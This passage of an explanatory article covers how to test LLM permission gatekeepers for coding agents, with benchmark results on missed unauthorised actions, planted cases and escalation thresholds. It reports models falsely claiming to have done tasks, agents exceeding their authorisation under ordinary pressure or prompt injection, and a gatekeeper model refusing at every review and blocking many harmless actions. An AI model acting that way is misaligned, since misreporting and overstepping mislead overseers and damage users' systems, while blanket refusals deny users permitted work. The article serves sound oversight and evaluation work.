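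A gatekeeper can also pass a test for the wrong reason. *SudoBench* (2026) examined 500 cases in which a model had passed by not carrying out a forbidden request. Lack of authorisation was the reason in 359 cases, but not in 50, and the remaining 91 were unclear. In the 50, the model had most often falsely reported doing the task.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports a similar result from giving Claude Code's gatekeeper a stronger model. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one because the new model refused to answer at the second stage of every review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

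### Planting dangerous actions

If 50 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous, a company would have to examine about 60,000 real requests to find 300 dangerous ones. It can instead plant dangerous actions among ordinary ones from real sessions and give the gatekeeper the same information it would have in use. The company can then measure recall on the planted actions and false blocks on the ordinary ones. If the gatekeeper can run commands to investigate, the test should run in a disposable copy of the server.

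At least two engineers who know the server should label the cases independently. They should see the request, the agent's earlier steps, the folder's contents and the build settings, but not the original reviewer's decision or rationale, which could sway them. Some ordinary actions will turn out to be dangerous, so the engineers should check every one that the gatekeeper blocks and a random sample of those it approves, without knowing which ones it blocked.

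If the gatekeeper gives each action a danger score, the developer can set the blocking threshold so that it blocks 1% of a separate set of harmless actions, then measure recall, the share of dangerous actions it blocks, at that threshold. Two gatekeepers' recall is comparable only if they have the same false block rate.

The company should also report results for each kind of action, because overall recall depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a gatekeeper misses 2% of dangerous deletions and 40% of dangerous scripts. Its overall miss rate is 5.8% if scripts make up a tenth of the planted cases and deletions the rest, but 21% if each makes up half. Rare kinds of action need their own results, as do kinds that never appeared in the training log. To test how the gatekeeper handles an unseen kind, the developer can remove all examples of one kind, such as database commands, from the training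 data and test on them.

### What AmPermBench measured

The labels must also be fair to the gatekeeper. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Code's auto mode on ambiguous requests, using a benchmark called AmPermBench. It has 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. Each request has a clear purpose but doesn't specify which items the agent may touch or how much risk it may take. Each also has a reference answer, so software can label the agent's actions.

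A company should test the whole system as well as the classifier, because an agent that can't delete a record with a command may edit the file that contains it. In auto mode, agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the unauthorised ones went through. More than a third of the 253 were file edits that auto mode allows without checking them with its classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

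*Explicit authorization scope* repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products.

| Product | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

On these figures, none of the products could reliably tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read (for example, that the user wanted to delete only their own files). When the rules were stated, miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell to 2% or 3%.

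The original test mostly measured the effect of missing information. A company's experts could create the same problem by labelling cases using unwritten rules that everyone on their team knows. For each case, they should note whether the gatekeeper had access to the rule. Logged rationales are most likely to help in cases where it didn't.

The researchers also judged the same 24 Claude Code actions three times under the same conditions and counted 13, 10 and 16 misses. One gatekeeper can therefore look better than another by luck in a single run of a small test.

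### How many cases are enough?

If a gatekeeper's true miss rate is *r*, its chance of catching all of *n* independent planted cases is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

A gatekeeper with a miss rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of catching all 300 cases. If a gatekeeper catches all 300, its miss rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. With no misses in *n* cases, this upper limit is about 3/*n*. One miss in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%, and three misses to about 2.6%.

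Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss. Dividing cases among categories weakens the result for each one. If 300 cases cover ten kinds of action equally, a test with no misses shows only that the miss rate for each kind is below about 10%.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but 300 variations on a few ideas are not. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that decide whether an agent has completed its task. One of their datasets had 520 sessions from only 13 tasks. Attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together, so the sessions contained about as much information as 30 independent ones. The usual correction is:

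effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of variations per idea, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. If a company writes ten variations on each of 30 ideas and the correlation is 0.5, its 300 cases provide about as much information as 55 independent cases. A perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below roughly 5%, so the company should add new ideas rather than more variations.

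### Why invented cases may not represent real ones

Planted cases, however many there are, can't show how often the gatekeeper will miss dangers that nobody thought to plant. The person who writes a case knows what makes it dangerous and may make this too obvious, whereas real accidents often involve something nobody considered. Invented cases can also be harder than real ones. Anthropic warns that auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks doesn't apply to real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

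The choice of invented cases can change the test result substantially. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running malicious code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When they included other categories, such as destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block and that researchers often agreed with the approvals, which suggests that some of the test's labels were too strict.

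Another approach is to start from real failures. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) takes reports of agents that exceeded their instructions, records the task the user assigned and the action that went too far, and recreates the situation in a sandbox. According to Pochampally, the benchmark has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases, and agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, so a test made up mostly of attacks would miss a large part of the problem.

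Real cases are biased toward failures that someone noticed and reported. A company could combine them with its own near misses and invented cases, and ask engineers to pick out the invented ones by style alone. If the engineers can, the gatekeeper may also be able to recognize them by style. Some cases should stay hidden from anyone who adjusts the gatekeeper, because a developer who keeps fixing misses on the same cases will eventually get a good score without making the gatekeeper any better at judging other actions.

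### An experiment to measure what reasons add

These tests can show whether a gatekeeper is safe, but not whether logged reasons made it safer. For that, a developer could extend the earlier comparison of real and shuffled reasons to four versions of one model:

- **Policy only.** The model receives a written policy and no training on the log.
- **Decisions.** It receives the same policy and trains on logged actions and decisions.
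- **Reasons.** It receives the same policy and trains on the same actions and decisions, with their reasons.
- **Shuffled reasons.** This is the same as the third version, except that each reason comes from another entry.

The three trained versions must use the same log entries, so the developer should leave out any entry without a reason. Otherwise, the versions with reasons might differ only because their training data included more rejections. Shuffled reasons should come from entries with a similar action and the same decision, so that an approved deletion gets the reason for another approved deletion. If most of those reasons are "old build files", shuffling will change very little, so the developer should report how many entries received a different reason.

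All four versions then judge the same planted cases, each with its threshold set to give the same false block rate.

| Result | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions beat policy only | The logged decisions contain useful information that the policy lacks |
| Policy only beats decisions | Training on the decisions did harm, perhaps because of careless approvals |
| Reasons beat both decisions and shuffled reasons | What reviewers wrote about each case helped |
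| Reasons and shuffled reasons tie, and both beat decisions | The gain came from general knowledge or the extra text, not from matching reasons to cases |
| Reasons and decisions tie | The reasons added nothing that the test could detect |
| Reasons beat decisions but not policy only | The reasons at most repaired damage from the decisions, so the log isn't worth using |

Collecting reasons for training is justified only if the third version beats all the others. Every version judges the same cases, so the developer can compare two versions on the cases that only one of them gets right. Suppose the gatekeeper trained with real reasons catches 24 dangers that the one trained with shuffled reasons misses, and misses ten that the other catches. If the two were equally good at catching dangers, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The developer should also train each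 version several times, because training involves chance.

Mismatched text helped Alderete and colleagues' prompt classifier, and it has also helped reasoning models. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models to solve mazes by writing out steps before the answer. Models trained on steps taken from other mazes did as well as those trained on the correct steps, and much better than those trained only on solutions.

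The two kinds of training can still produce different results on unfamiliar problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school-level maths problems and tested them on problems that needed more steps. Models trained on correct reasoning did far better on these than models trained on reasoning from other problems. So real and shuffled reasons might work equally well for familiar deletions, while only the real ones help with a new tool. The developer should compare all four versions separately on new kinds of action.

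### When to hand a case to a person

Escalation makes sense when a person's check costs less than the expected harm from deciding automatically. As in the earlier formula for blocking, *p* is the chance of danger, and *A* and *B* are the losses from a false approval and a false block. If a check costs *H* and the person always decides correctly, the gatekeeper should:

- approve if *p* < *H*/*A*
- block if *p* > 1 − *H*/*B*
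- escalate in between

In the earlier deletion example, a wrong approval loses 200 hours, a wrong block loses six minutes, and a human check takes two minutes. With those figures, the gatekeeper should approve the deletion if the chance that it is dangerous is below one in 6,000, block it if the chance is above two-thirds, and otherwise escalate.

These thresholds lead to far too much escalation if the reviewer isn't paying attention. When a reviewer misses a share *m* of dangerous actions, escalating costs *H* + *mpA*. If reviewers miss 86.4% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, escalating is never the cheapest choice for this deletion, whatever the value of *p*. Escalation can be worthwhile only if reviewers miss fewer than about two-thirds of dangerous actions. The company therefore also has to plant test cases among the escalated actions and measure how well reviewers handle them.

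The gatekeeper's calibration also needs testing. An estimated 10% chance of danger is easy to check, but confirming an estimate of one in 6,000 would take about 18,000 similar actions, none of them dangerous. It is more practical to rank actions by score and choose a threshold based on the errors above and below it.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people when models compare chatbot answers. A cheap model decides only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger one. On one set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding nearly 80% of the cases. But if a company set the threshold from its approval log, the method would guarantee agreement with the logged approvals, including the careless ones.

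Gan and colleagues instead limit the share of automatic decisions that are wrong, with separate limits for accepting and rejecting an agent's work. This needs a change for a gatekeeper. If only 0.5% of requests are dangerous, approving everything would satisfy a 1% limit on wrong approvals. The company should limit the share of *dangerous* actions that the gatekeeper approves. It could adapt their procedure as follows:

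1. Score the planted cases and group them by the idea behind them.
2. Draw groups at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original set. Do this thousands of times and calculate the miss rate at each possible threshold.
3. Keep the thresholds whose miss rate stays within the limit in at least 95% of the draws, or more if there are many thresholds to compare.
4. Choose the one that sends people the fewest actions, and check it on new ideas.

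Drawing whole groups matters because related sessions are not independent. When Gan and colleagues used the standard method, which treats them as independent, it approved automatic decisions for 98% of one dataset. The error rate then exceeded the limit in 17.5% of their draws, although the method is supposed to keep that share to 5% or less. If the gatekeeper missed nothing in the original cases, redrawing can't show how uncertain its miss rate is, because every draw will show a rate of zero. The 3/*n* limit, with *n* corrected for related cases, still applies.

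A gatekeeper should escalate unfamiliar kinds of action, and actions it recognises as unauthorised, to a person whatever their score. In one run from *Explicit authorization scope* with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed limited. A person could have said whether the user would accept that damage.

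The gatekeeper should also ask for the specific information it needs. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with a fixed message telling them to go ahead, the agents acted after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but after only 65% of questions that offered an alternative and 33% of questions about timing. Clicking "approve" wouldn't establish whether the archive holds the only copies of the installers, so the gatekeeper should ask the engineer that directly.
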